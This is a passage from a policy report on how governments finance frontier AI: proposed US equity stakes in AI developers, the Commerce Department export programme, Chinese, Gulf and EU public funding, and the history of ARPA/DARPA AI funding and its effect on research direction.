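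Free shares could still affect the government's judgement. Suppose the state owned 5% of Anthropic at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and officials wanted to block a model they thought unsafe. If blocking it reduced the company's value by a tenth, the public fund would lose $7.5 billion. Running the fund independently of the regulator would weaken this conflict of interest, but the same elected leaders would probably be responsible for both.

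Owning shares could also lead the government to favour some companies over others. Altman's version would reduce this problem among the leading developers, since they would all give the same percentage, but it would not help a new competitor in which the state had no shares. Non-voting shares would prevent officials from choosing a company's directors, but not from giving it easier permits or better contracts.

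### Export support and the "national champions"

On 15 November 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration planned to name more than two dozen AI "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, to help them expand abroad and compete with Chinese companies. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to CNA's *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'*.

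The next day the Commerce Department announced that it had selected 33 groups of companies for its export programme, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. The groups are led by 19 "anchor" companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake. The programme had received 78 applications. Each group offers foreign buyers a complete package of hardware, data tools, models, security and applications.

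It isn't clear whether these groups are the reported champions under another name. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen* cites the export programme's website for the benefits of champion status, which suggests that the groups and the champions belong to the same programme. But *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, treats the list of champions as a further plan. We can't tell by comparing the number of groups with the number of champions, because each group includes companies besides its anchor.

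The Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* offers selected companies government advocacy abroad, faster handling of export licences and priority access to federal financing, but it doesn't promise a grant or a contract. Any loan or guarantee would count as state financing as defined here if it helped pay for development, but the programme exists to sell American AI that is ready for customers. It would contribute to AGI mainly by bringing in extra revenue that companies could invest in new models.

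Faster licensing may be worth more than the financing, because the government decides which exports need a licence. On the day it announced the groups, it also tightened the rules on advanced chips. IT之家, citing TechCrunch, reports that exporters will need a licence to send such chips to foreign data centres that might provide a lot of computing power to companies in restricted countries. The licensing rules now also cover Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. As these rules get stricter, companies benefit more from faster licensing, and the government gains more influence over companies it doesn't own.

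### The measures compared

In the table, "enacted" includes decisions the executive branch has put into effect without a new law.

| Measure | Money to the company | Votes or other control | Secrecy conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | Awards to research teams, which may include companies; industry contributes $2.5 billion in kind | Government chooses projects and can use inventions | Secure access to some data, such as health records | Enacted; 2027 funding undecided in late November |
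| Intel stake | $8.9 billion, in place of grants | No board seat or management rights | None announced with the shares | Enacted, August 2025 |
| Altman's 5% | None | Not settled | None announced | Reported proposal |
| Sanders's 50% tax in shares | None | Potentially large if the shares carry votes | Not its purpose | Proposed in a bill |
| Trump's suggested stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic | Depends on whether the state pays | Not settled | None announced | Suggested |
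| Stake in Nvidia | None agreed | None agreed | None announced | Discussed; Bessent dismissed it in August 2025 |
| AI export programme | Priority access to federal financing, but no promised grant | Government vets packages and licenses exports | None announced for research | Enacted; first groups selected in November 2026 |
| "National champions" list | Possible access to federal financing | No public ownership reported | None reported | Reported |

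The Intel purchase is the only enacted measure that gave the government shares, and Intel is not a frontier AI developer. None of the measures' public terms requires a developer to keep its research secret. The government's unpublished framework for reviewing new models applies to companies whether or not they receive public money.

The proposals need approval from different people. Altman's plan could begin once the companies consent and there is a public fund to hold the shares. Sanders needs Congress to pass a tax, and he will have to reintroduce his bill if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027. To buy a large stake in OpenAI or Anthropic, Trump would probably need money from Congress, which has already refused his much smaller request for the Department of Energy's AI and quantum office.

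## How do China, the Gulf states and Europe finance frontier AI?

China, the Gulf states and the European Union all put public money into AI but spend it on different things. China's government pays mainly for chips and data centres, while private companies have built most of the country's leading models. Gulf sovereign wealth funds buy shares in US frontier companies. The EU plans to buy computing time in data centres that are not yet built. None of the three has yet produced a frontier model in a state-run laboratory.

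### China's public money

Most of China's public funding for AI goes to things developers use, and relatively little to the developers themselves. The largest fund, usually called the Big Fund, is for chips, and its main shareholders are the finance ministry and state banks.

| Source | Date | Amount | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, first two phases | 2014 and 2019 | 343 billion yuan | Chip factories, design and equipment |
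| Big Fund, third phase | May 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($47 billion) | The same |
| Bank of China pledge | January 2025 | 1 trillion yuan over five years | Loans and other finance for the AI supply chain |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | January 2025 | 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) | Shares in AI companies |
| Shanghai subsidies | July 2025 | 1 billion yuan | Vouchers for computing, models and data |

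These sums don't form a single budget because borrowers have to repay the bank's loans, the funds invest over many years, and many of the chips are not for AI.

Cities such as Shanghai issue vouchers that cover part of a company's computing bill, which makes training a model cheaper without the city having to decide what kind of model it should be. Some provinces also subsidise electricity. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had cut power bills by up to half for some data centres, provided they used Chinese chips. Those chips need more electricity than Nvidia's to do the same work, so the subsidy partly offsets the extra cost.

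The state provides a large share of China's AI investment. Bank of America estimated in mid-2025 that the country's AI capital expenditure could reach $98 billion that year, with about $56 billion from the government and $24 billion from the big internet companies. The government's spending would be roughly 0.3% of China's GDP, not far below the Manhattan Project's peak share of US GDP. But the money was spread across many regions and projects, so no single laboratory had all of it.

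China also has state-backed AI laboratories. The science ministry and the Beijing city government supported the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence from its founding in 2018, and Shanghai AI Laboratory followed in 2020. In June 2021 the Beijing academy announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion weights, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. The comparison overstated Wu Dao's advantage, because the model used only some of its weights at a time, but for a while a state-backed laboratory looked competitive. The academy may have done more for Chinese AI through its researchers, who helped start companies, than through its models. Tang Jie, who led Wu Dao, had already co-founded Zhipu AI, and Yang Zhilin, who worked on it, founded Moonshot AI in 2023.

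### Who paid for the leading Chinese models?

DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, began with money from financial trading. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, ran a hedge fund called High-Flyer. According to 鉅亨網's *AI界最強鯰魚！DeepSeek兩年衝出兆元身價 市場為何又開始懷疑？*, High-Flyer used AI in almost all its trading strategies by the end of 2017 and made AI its main direction in 2018. By 2021 it had built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia chips for around 1 billion yuan. DeepSeek started in July 2023.

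DeepSeek released the V3 and R1 models that made it famous, and their successor V4 in April 2026, before it took any outside investment. The state therefore held no shares in the company when these models were built. DeepSeek could still have benefited from smaller forms of help, such as tax relief or cheap electricity, but nobody has shown that its early models depended on them.

DeepSeek first raised outside money in June 2026. The round brought in more than $7.4 billion at a valuation above $50 billion, including about $3 billion from Liang himself, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. The National AI Industry Investment Fund had at one point planned to lead the round, but it put in about $150 million, which was 2% of the total and bought at most 0.3% of the company.

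The state fund got better terms than the other investors. Most outside investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, received no votes, and could not sell for five years. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that the fund invested directly and kept its voting rights. Outlook Business' *China's AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* adds that the fund is also exempt from the five-year restriction. The fund's 0.3% vote can't defeat a founder who owned nearly 90% before the round, but the state hardly needs the vote, since it can already influence DeepSeek through regulation.

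State money may matter more to DeepSeek's next models. In October 2026 the company raised about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion), and its largest investors included the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions also invested.

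China's large internet companies pay for AI from their own businesses, as Google and Amazon do. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, said in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than six times the size of the National AI Industry Investment Fund. The Financial Times reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned about $23 billion of capital expenditure for 2026.

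Zhipu is the main exception. A state-backed Hangzhou fund joined a round of more than 1 billion yuan ($137 million) in March 2025, and the state-backed Zhongguancun Science City had joined a 3 billion yuan round three months earlier, according to HotNews.ro's *Unul dintre „tigrii AI” chinezești obține o finanțare uriașă*. Zhipu said it would use the March investment to improve its GLM models and serve businesses in the region around Hangzhou. It is the best Chinese evidence that state investment can help produce a competitive model, but Alibaba and Tencent also invested, so the effect of the state money is hard to separate from theirs.

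### What did the Chinese state supply instead?

The Chinese state's biggest contribution is probably to chips. US export rules stop Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips, so they need a domestic supply. The Big Fund invested in SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, which makes AI processors for Huawei, and DeepSeek's V4 runs on Huawei chips. DeepSeek has also worked with Huawei and other chip companies to make their chips better at running large models.

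This support has not removed the shortage. An analyst quoted by Outlook Business said that DeepSeek has no reason to match its US rivals' computing budgets while it can't buy the most advanced American hardware. If that is right, permission to import chips, which would cost the Chinese treasury nothing, would help DeepSeek more than another $10 billion from the state.

The state also paid for much of the researchers' education. Liang studied at Zhejiang University, a public institution. In a 2025 study for the Hoover Institution, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston traced the careers of more than 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers and found that over half had never left China to study or work. A country can't build this kind of workforce in a two- or three-year crash programme.

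### Is there a Chinese national programme for AGI?

Chinese leaders have taken an interest in AGI, though official texts are ambiguous about it. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership body, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either AGI or the general-purpose AI that already exists. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 has clearer aims, which China could meet without building AGI. It calls for more than 70% adoption of new AI devices and software agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

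The first of two competing readings, argued in the Cairo Review, is that Beijing steers private companies and mainly wants AI to spread through the economy. The Review cites the five-year plan that began in 2026, under which the government will buy and lease computing and evaluate models, and official pressure on state-owned companies to build more computing capacity. Beijing can allocate chips, license models and direct purchases, so it has little need to seize a laboratory, and a takeover might drive away the researchers who make the laboratory valuable. *Full Stack* (2025), a RAND study by Kyle Chan and colleagues, similarly describes Chinese industrial policy as supporting every layer of the industry, from chips to applications, with private companies doing much of the work.

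William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argue in studies from 2025 that the Chinese state is backing a route to AGI that relies less on ever larger language models and more on systems that learn by acting in the world. Their main example is Wuhan, where public institutes and companies are testing such systems in the city itself. On this view, anyone who looks only at DeepSeek and Alibaba will miss the national effort. Some other US analysts regard China's private laboratories as effectively nationalised. The Cairo Review considers that view incomplete.

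Hannas and Chang have good evidence that the state funds research aimed at AGI, but much less evidence of a programme on the scale of Levin and Maas's runway project. DeepSeek's financing also fits state-funded research better than a programme of that scale. A government that had made AGI a national project would be unlikely to accept a stake of only 0.3% in its most prominent developer, or to let the founder control the votes of nearly all the other shareholders. The government might still have a separate, secret project, but it would have to compete with Chinese companies for scarce chips.

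Beijing could tighten its control of AI without changing who pays for it. Officials have reportedly limited some AI researchers' foreign travel, for example. The Cairo Review lists events that might lead Beijing to go further, including a crisis over Taiwan, a serious AI accident, an essential company refusing state guidance, or proof that US laboratories had crossed a dangerous threshold. Even then, the Review expects tighter licensing and compulsory government access before any formal seizure.

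### Gulf money in US companies

The Gulf states have plenty of money but few frontier researchers, so they have mostly invested in foreign AI developers. The main investors are Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund; MGX, an AI investment company that Mubadala co-founded in 2024; the Qatar Investment Authority; and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund.

| Date | Investor | Deal | Rights made public |
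|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Mubadala | About $500 million of existing Anthropic shares, sold by the bankrupt exchange FTX | No votes |
| October 2024 | MGX | Part of OpenAI's $6.6 billion round | No board seat announced |
| December 2024 | MGX and Qatar | Part of a $6 billion round at xAI, the maker of the Grok models | No board seat announced |
| January 2025 | MGX | Founding investor in Stargate, a US data-centre venture | OpenAI responsible for operations, SoftBank for finance |
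| September 2025 | Qatar | Part of Anthropic's $13 billion round | No board seat announced |
| February 2026 | MGX | Co-leader of part of Anthropic's $30 billion round | No board seat announced |
| February 2026 | Humain | $3 billion in xAI | Minority stake, later exchanged for SpaceX shares |

US law gives foreign investors a reason to stay passive. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a government body that reviews deals for security risks, can examine even a small stake in a sensitive technology company if it comes with a board or observer seat, access to private technical information, or a say in important decisions. An investor that wants only a financial return can avoid much of this scrutiny by giving up those rights.

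The funds also invest in data centres. In October 2025 a group that included MGX, BlackRock and Nvidia agreed to buy the US company Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. In Abu Dhabi, the state-linked company G42 is building Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt data centre that OpenAI and Oracle will operate. Besides money, the UAE needed US permission to import the chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to each of G42 and Humain.

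Only some of these deals count as state financing of AGI. When Mubadala bought FTX's shares in Anthropic, the money went to FTX's creditors, not to Anthropic. The later funding rounds gave developers new cash, so the state funds' purchases in those rounds are state financing under the definition used here, even though the states neither employ the researchers nor direct the work. Companies rarely publish what each investor contributed, so the exact share of "private" capital behind US AI that comes from these states is unknown.

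In a message to staff that Wired published in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that $100 billion or more in capital was available in the Middle East and wrote that staying at the frontier would be much harder without it. He was acknowledging that private capital elsewhere might not be enough. By November 2026, however, demand for Anthropic's shares was high enough that the company could probably have replaced its Gulf backers. Their money may have been more important earlier, when Anthropic had lower sales and fewer alternatives.

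Amodei also warned in the message that investors without formal rights could gain influence, because a company that hopes they will invest in the next round will be reluctant to offend them. He saw a greater danger in building the largest training clusters in the Gulf. A government could cut off the electricity to a data centre on its territory or send in soldiers, which gives it more power over a model than a shareholder without votes has.

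The UAE has also tried to build models. Its state-funded Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B in September 2023 and said it performed somewhere between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Falcon was among the best openly available models at the time, but the institute did not keep up with the leading companies. Two years later, a state-funded university in Abu Dhabi introduced a reasoning model called K2 Think. The university built it on Qwen, a free model from the Chinese company Alibaba, because this was easier than training its own model from scratch.

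### Europe's gigafactories

The EU's main plan is to support up to seven "AI gigafactories", large data centres where European companies, researchers and public bodies could train and run models. EuroHPC JU, the body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, sets the minimum sizes in its *Tender Specifications* (2026). A medium-sized site needs computing power equal to at least 75,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and a large one at least 100,000. EuroHPC JU's most powerful existing machine for AI, JUPITER in Germany, is equivalent to about 24,000 H100s.

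Companies raise the money to build the EU's AI gigafactories, and the EU and national governments promise to buy computing time once a site is running. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), from the digital-policy think tank Open Future, puts the cost of each site at €4 billion to €5 billion or more. The EU may commit up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and member states must at least match it. In *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), EuroHPC JU calls this public money an "anchor customer" and expects it to attract more than €20 billion of private investment.

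| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number | 4 | 3 |
| EU money per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site, second phase | €400 million | €800 million |
| EU money for all sites | €2 billion | €3 billion |

The amounts per site come from The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. Equal national contributions bring the EU's €5 billion to €10 billion. Governments had originally planned to provide €20 billion, according to e15's *Evropský sen o AI gigatovárnách vázne na papírování*.

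Only €1 billion of the EU's money is available now. The other €4 billion depends on the budget that starts in 2028, which governments have not agreed on. If national governments match the EU's 17% contribution to a project, the public share is 34%. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* notes that these percentages apply only to the cost of the AI chips, not to buildings, network connections, staff or electricity. For a €5 billion site with €3 billion of chips, the two contributions would total about €1 billion, or a fifth of the full cost.

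Europe's AI gigafactory programme has moved slowly. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said officials had expected four or five proposals in an early call for interest and received 77, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). The Commission once planned to choose the winners by the end of 2025, but it opened the tender only in July 2026, with a deadline of 12 November. By late October nobody had bid, and the organisers moved the deadline to 3 December, as Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported. The lack of early bids means little in itself, since companies often wait until the last days.

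The next delay had more to do with governments. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives medium-sized projects until 4 February 2027, so that member states can finish their budget procedures and commit their share. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that the deadline for large projects has since moved again, to 30 December. Virkkunen hopes projects can start within a year. A site would then have up to 18 months after its contract is signed to begin operating, so the first may not open until 2028 or 2029.

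Several groups are still preparing bids for AI gigafactories. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* describes a bid led by Telefónica with the Spanish government and Santander, and another in which Telia and Nokia would spread a gigafactory over four Nordic and Baltic countries. Deutsche Telekom is considering a bid but is wary of the economics. Unnamed participants cited by Fakti.bg doubt that enough European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. They also object to a requirement to split capacity equally between training and running models, because they think customers want about 30% for training and 70% for running them.

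If European demand is too low, the operators may turn to US technology companies for customers. Open Future points out that the tender lets large global cloud providers act as anchor customers and exempts some of their services from its sovereignty conditions. The EU could therefore reduce the financial risk of data centres that serve the companies it wants to depend on less. It also relies on US suppliers for the equipment and has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm.

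The whole plan is small compared with one frontier company's budget. At $1.15 to the euro, €10 billion is $11.5 billion, slightly less than Anthropic would spend on research computing in a year at its early 2026 rate. If national governments match the €1 billion now available from the EU, the combined €2 billion would cover about ten weeks of that spending. The hoped-for €20 billion of private money would bring the plan's total to about $35 billion, spread over seven sites and several years, whereas Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round in May 2026.

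The gigafactories would not create a European frontier company, because the plan pays for computing without choosing anyone to build a model. Europe's best-known developer, Mistral, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 in a round led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. The French state bank Bpifrance also invested. Mistral could benefit from cheaper computing, but it would share the gigafactories with universities, hospitals and small businesses.

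### Money, chips, talent and results

The UAE is richer for its size than almost any other state that wants frontier AI. It funded a good model in 2023 but did not gain a lasting place among the leaders. DeepSeek became competitive with far less money because it already had skilled researchers, a stock of chips and an owner willing to fund research without quick profits. These cases suggest that money helps most where those other conditions are already met.

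The US government controls all three regions' access to the best chips. It has denied them to China, rationed them to the Gulf states and promised them to Europe. China has spent public money on its own chip industry for over a decade, but its developers still complain of shortages. The case for state financing is therefore stronger for chip manufacturing than for model development, because manufacturing takes longer to pay off and a Chinese company that can't import chips has no private supplier to turn to.

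States find it harder to keep researchers than machines. People from the Beijing academy went on to run private companies, and Mistral's founders had worked at Google DeepMind and Meta. A government can pay to train experts while a company, perhaps a foreign one, gets most of the benefit.

None of these states has yet given one laboratory a frontier company's budget, enough advanced chips and the freedom to hire whom it likes, so their record is poor evidence that such a laboratory would fail. DeepSeek may soon offer a better test of state investment, since its next models will be the first it has built with money from state-backed shareholders. The test will be imperfect because Tencent and CATL will also be funding those models.

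## How does state money change what researchers work on?

State money changes research mainly through the conditions attached to it. In the 1960s the US Defense Department gave AI laboratories broad grants, and researchers largely chose their own problems. From 1969 the department increasingly asked for military uses and quick results, and the work shifted towards applications, although total funding later grew. A national AGI programme could take either approach. Companies steer research too, so state funding has to be compared with the commercial funding it would add to or replace.

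### ARPA's broad grants

AI research began with private money. According to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of US support for computing, the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 Dartmouth summer workshop that launched the field. Bell Laboratories and IBM supported some of the first researchers, but IBM soon lost interest, and an internal report from around 1960 argued strongly against broad support for AI.

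Early military support was small and sometimes informal. In 1957 a military-funded electronics laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. In return, they verbally agreed to help supervise some mathematics students. McCarthy went on to develop LISP, a programming language for symbolic reasoning. LISP had no particular military purpose, but its automatic memory management later influenced Java and other widely used languages.

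The Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), opened a computing office in 1962 and soon turned AI into a much larger field. It concentrated its money on MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University, and later added the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). J.C.R. Licklider, the office's first director, told the military that AI would improve command-and-control systems, but he and his immediate successors also paid for work on theorem proving, language, graphics and robots. One large MIT project spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon recalled that researchers could build the field "in whatever fashion we thought best".

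These grants covered a broad range of subjects but favoured certain centres, so researchers elsewhere had less chance of support, however good their ideas. Still, for ten to fifteen years the leading groups could work largely without pursuing immediate applications, and their graduate programmes grew quickly.

### The demand for military relevance

ARPA's funding narrowed from 1969, when Lawrence Roberts took over the computing office. He turned AI into a formal programme with its own budget line, which he had to justify to the Pentagon and Congress. That November, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding research without a "direct and apparent" link to a specific military function. A year later Congress loosened the wording so that a potential link was enough, but ARPA's managers kept asking for practical uses.

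The National Research Council found that after the change, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford kept most of their AI money but had to write more interim reports and produce more tangible results. The Defense Department also transferred several basic computing programmes to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency that funds university research.

In speech recognition, a fixed target cut short some useful work. In 1971 Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years, with another five planned. He wanted a machine that understood 10,000 words from any speaker, but his advisers recommended 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a few people on a limited subject. A Carnegie Mellon system called HARPY came closest to the goal and may have exceeded it. But DARPA had not fully settled in advance how to test the systems, and some of its managers thought the programme had failed.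 DARPA cancelled the second five years. IBM and other companies continued the research, and the agency did not return to it on a large scale until 1984.

The programme's most valuable result came from an approach that few people in the field favoured. Most researchers were trying to give machines knowledge of grammar and context. James and Janet Baker, two students at Carnegie Mellon, instead calculated how likely words were to follow one another. In 1997 their company, Dragon Systems, released a dictation program that could follow continuous speech. This was 26 years after Roberts had started the programme, so a five-year review could not have measured the benefit.

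Milestones can also help. When DARPA resumed speech research, its managers and the researchers agreed on the tests beforehand and ran them every year. Laboratories could see which methods worked and quickly adopted them. However, the National Research Council notes that everyone copying the current winner may have reduced the range of approaches.

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician with no expertise in AI, to review the field. In his 1973 report, he argued that methods that solved toy problems failed on real ones because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. He was especially critical of robotics. Most British AI groups then lost support, though a few, including one at Edinburgh, survived.

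The Lighthill report's effect on research in the United States is less clear. A Defense Department panel that included leading AI researchers raised some of the same questions, and DARPA moved money out of robotics. That hurt SRI, whose work on a robot called Shakey had produced planning methods of lasting value. The sociologist James Fleck thought the report had considerably sharpened the focus of AI research, while the AI researcher Saul Amarel said it "didn't affect this country". DARPA was already asking for military relevance, so the report's own effect is hard to isolate.

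### The Strategic Computing Initiative

DARPA made its most ambitious promises about AI in 1983, when it announced the Strategic Computing Initiative and committed $1 billion over ten years. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) traces the idea to Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, who wanted funding for his fellow computer scientists. The programme therefore began at least partly with researchers who needed money and devised a case for it.

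Kahn did not want to promise particular military products, because he thought technological progress was too uncertain. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, was willing to name applications and had more success in selling the programme to Washington, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. DARPA chose one for each service:

- a vehicle for the Army that could drive itself
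- a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force, to advise a pilot during a mission
- a battle-management system for the Navy

DARPA expected these applications to drive advances in the underlying technology. A self-driving vehicle, for example, would need better computer vision, which would need faster processors. DARPA relied on inventions that did not yet exist, whereas Apollo's engineers worked mostly from established science.

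The results were mixed. In an early test in 1985, the Army vehicle followed a road for about a kilometre at roughly walking pace. It later went faster, but it never became useful to the military. The pilot's associate ran in simulations and did not enter service. The Navy had more success, with its Pacific Fleet using some of the planning software. Contractors struggled to meet the most visible milestones, partly because the AI was not good enough and partly because it was hard to fit into larger systems. The programme also encouraged investment in expensive computers built to run LISP, an industry that collapsed when cheaper general-purpose workstations improved.

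Some of the benefits came outside the three showpieces. Speech recognition improved, and Dragon Systems won its first DARPA contract in 1986. By 1989 Carnegie Mellon researchers, partly funded by the initiative, had a small neural network steering a van. Neural networks, which learn from examples, are the basis of today's frontier models, but they were a minor part of a programme that relied heavily on expert systems, which follow rules written by people. During the Gulf War of 1990–91 the US military used a DARPA-funded planning tool called DART to help move troops and supplies. A former DARPA director reportedly said that DART justified the agency's whole investment in AI. He was not a neutral judge, but the claim is plausible if the tool saved enough time and transport.

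Federal spending on AI research grew and became more applied, according to figures from the National Research Council:

| US federal AI research | 1984 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | $44.1 million | $86.0 million |
| Applied research outside Strategic Computing | $12.5 million | $73.0 million |
| Strategic Computing, all counted as applied | $49.0 million | $115.0 million |
| Total | $105.6 million | $274.0 million |
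| Basic research as a share of the total | 42% | 31% |

Funding for basic research nearly doubled, so the initiative did not simply take money from it. But funding for applied research tripled, and much of the increase for basic research came from agencies outside the Defense Department. About 60% of the initiative's money went to industry. More than 20 of the 30 main contractors doing software or AI work were established defence companies.

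The initiative might have disappointed even with civilian goals, if they had been as difficult as its military ones. Gwern, in *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, suggests that many of the initiative's aims were premature, as Levin and Maas also think, and that no amount of effort would have removed the bottlenecks. The military goals probably affected which problems people worked on more than whether they could solve them.

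Another criticism is that the money could have been better spent. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in the same period with almost no financial support, and wonders what the initiative might have achieved by funding networks instead of AI. But Berners-Lee worked at CERN, a laboratory that European governments fund, and the web ran on an internet that DARPA had helped create. The initiative also funded some networking. The web therefore better supports letting publicly funded researchers follow their own ideas than spending less public money.

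### Did military money redirect physics?

Historians of physics have argued about the same question in a case involving far more money. After 1945 the armed forces and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear weapons programme, supplied most of the federal money for physics at US universities.

Paul Forman argued in a 1987 article, *Behind Quantum Electronics*, that military money had redirected physics towards techniques and devices the military could use, while physicists believed they were free. He used budgets to show how heavily physicists depended on the military, then examined fields the services wanted to develop, such as microwaves, atomic clocks and the maser, a microwave amplifier that led to the laser. Charles Townes, who invented the maser, worked in a Columbia University laboratory that the armed services funded. He had the idea in 1951 while in Washington for a meeting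 of a Navy-sponsored committee on very short radio waves.

Daniel Kevles replied to Forman in 1990 in *Cold War and Hot Physics*. He objected that Forman assumed a "true" physics from which the military had diverted researchers. To Kevles, physics is what physicists do at a given time. He also argued that the armed services wanted a pool of expert physicists as well as new devices, so they had a reason to support basic research, and that physicists who advised the government helped decide which research to fund. The study of elementary particles grew rapidly with government money despite having little military use.

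Forman's budgets establish that physicists depended on the military, and the history of the maser shows how a military interest could lead to a particular invention. Neither can show what the same people would have done with civilian funding. Townes also wanted to study molecules for their own sake, and he later used masers in astronomy. Kevles's evidence establishes that military funding left room for curiosity, but it can't rule out that physicists gradually adopted their sponsors' interests as their own. A list of fields that flourished also leaves out any that never got started.

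The AI budgets of the 1980s could support both historians. Funding for basic research nearly doubled, as Kevles might emphasise, but its share of the total fell by a quarter, which might matter more to Forman. They disagree partly about whether to judge state funding by what established researchers could still do or by what the whole field became. A generous national programme could give today's theorists more money and still draw most newcomers into other work.

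The period after 1969 offers a slightly better test, because the main AI laboratories kept most of their funding while its conditions changed. Their work became more applied, which favours Forman's side. But some researchers had already begun applied work. In 1965, four years before the Mansfield Amendment, a Stanford team began DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds. Its first funding included a grant from NASA, which hoped to analyse material on other planets, but the team also wanted to study scientific reasoning. Changes in the field and in its funding probably reinforced each other.

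### How funders steer research

Funders rarely have to order researchers to change subject, because researchers write proposals to match what an agency wants. Many projects that don't fit never begin. This influence leaves little trace in the archives, which is one reason Forman and Kevles could disagree about such a well-documented period.

Milestones affect work that is already under way. A team that must show a moving vehicle by a certain date will fix whatever stops the vehicle, even if a more general study of vision would be more useful ten years later. Deadlines help when the remaining problems are mostly engineering. They do more harm when nobody knows which line of research will work, because a team can lose its funding before a slow approach has been fairly tested.

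State money also shapes research through the students it supports, a slower effect that can last for decades. Doctoral students often work on their supervisor's grant and then build a career on what they learned. The Bakers moved from Rockefeller University to Carnegie Mellon, a main contractor in DARPA's speech programme, because Rockefeller lacked experts and suitable computers. The programme ended soon after they finished their doctorates, but they kept working on speech for more than twenty years. The people trained by even a short-lived AGI programme could influence research long after its budget ended.

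Equipment determines which experiments researchers can run. After the Second World War, physicists had microwave equipment left over from radar work, which made some questions cheap to study. In 1965 ARPA gave Stanford more money, which let it improve its computers and start five large AI projects. A cluster of AI chips has more uses than a microwave amplifier, but it is most valuable to researchers whose methods need enormous amounts of computing. A state that built one and charged little for its use would encourage more research that uses those methods.

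A customer can also influence research by setting conditions on what it will use. If an important buyer refuses a product with certain safeguards, the developer has less reason to work on those safeguards. This can affect research that the buyer did not pay for.

### Federal science money in 2026

The US government has proposed to spend much less on general science while it expands the Genesis Mission. The president's 2027 budget request would cut NSF funding from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion, according to *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026). That reduction of $4.8 billion a year is nearly as large as the whole Genesis commitment. The cut is only a request, and Congress left the NSF's budget almost unchanged after a similar one the year before.

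If Congress agreed, more research would have to fit subjects the government chose. NSF grants mostly go to projects that scientists propose, across nearly every field. Genesis invited teams to apply AI to more than 20 national challenges, including nuclear energy, advanced manufacturing and biotechnology. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official whom Liu interviewed, welcomed the Genesis money but did not think it could replace the NSF. He expects future advances in AI to come partly from biologists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists, whose work might not qualify for an AI programme.

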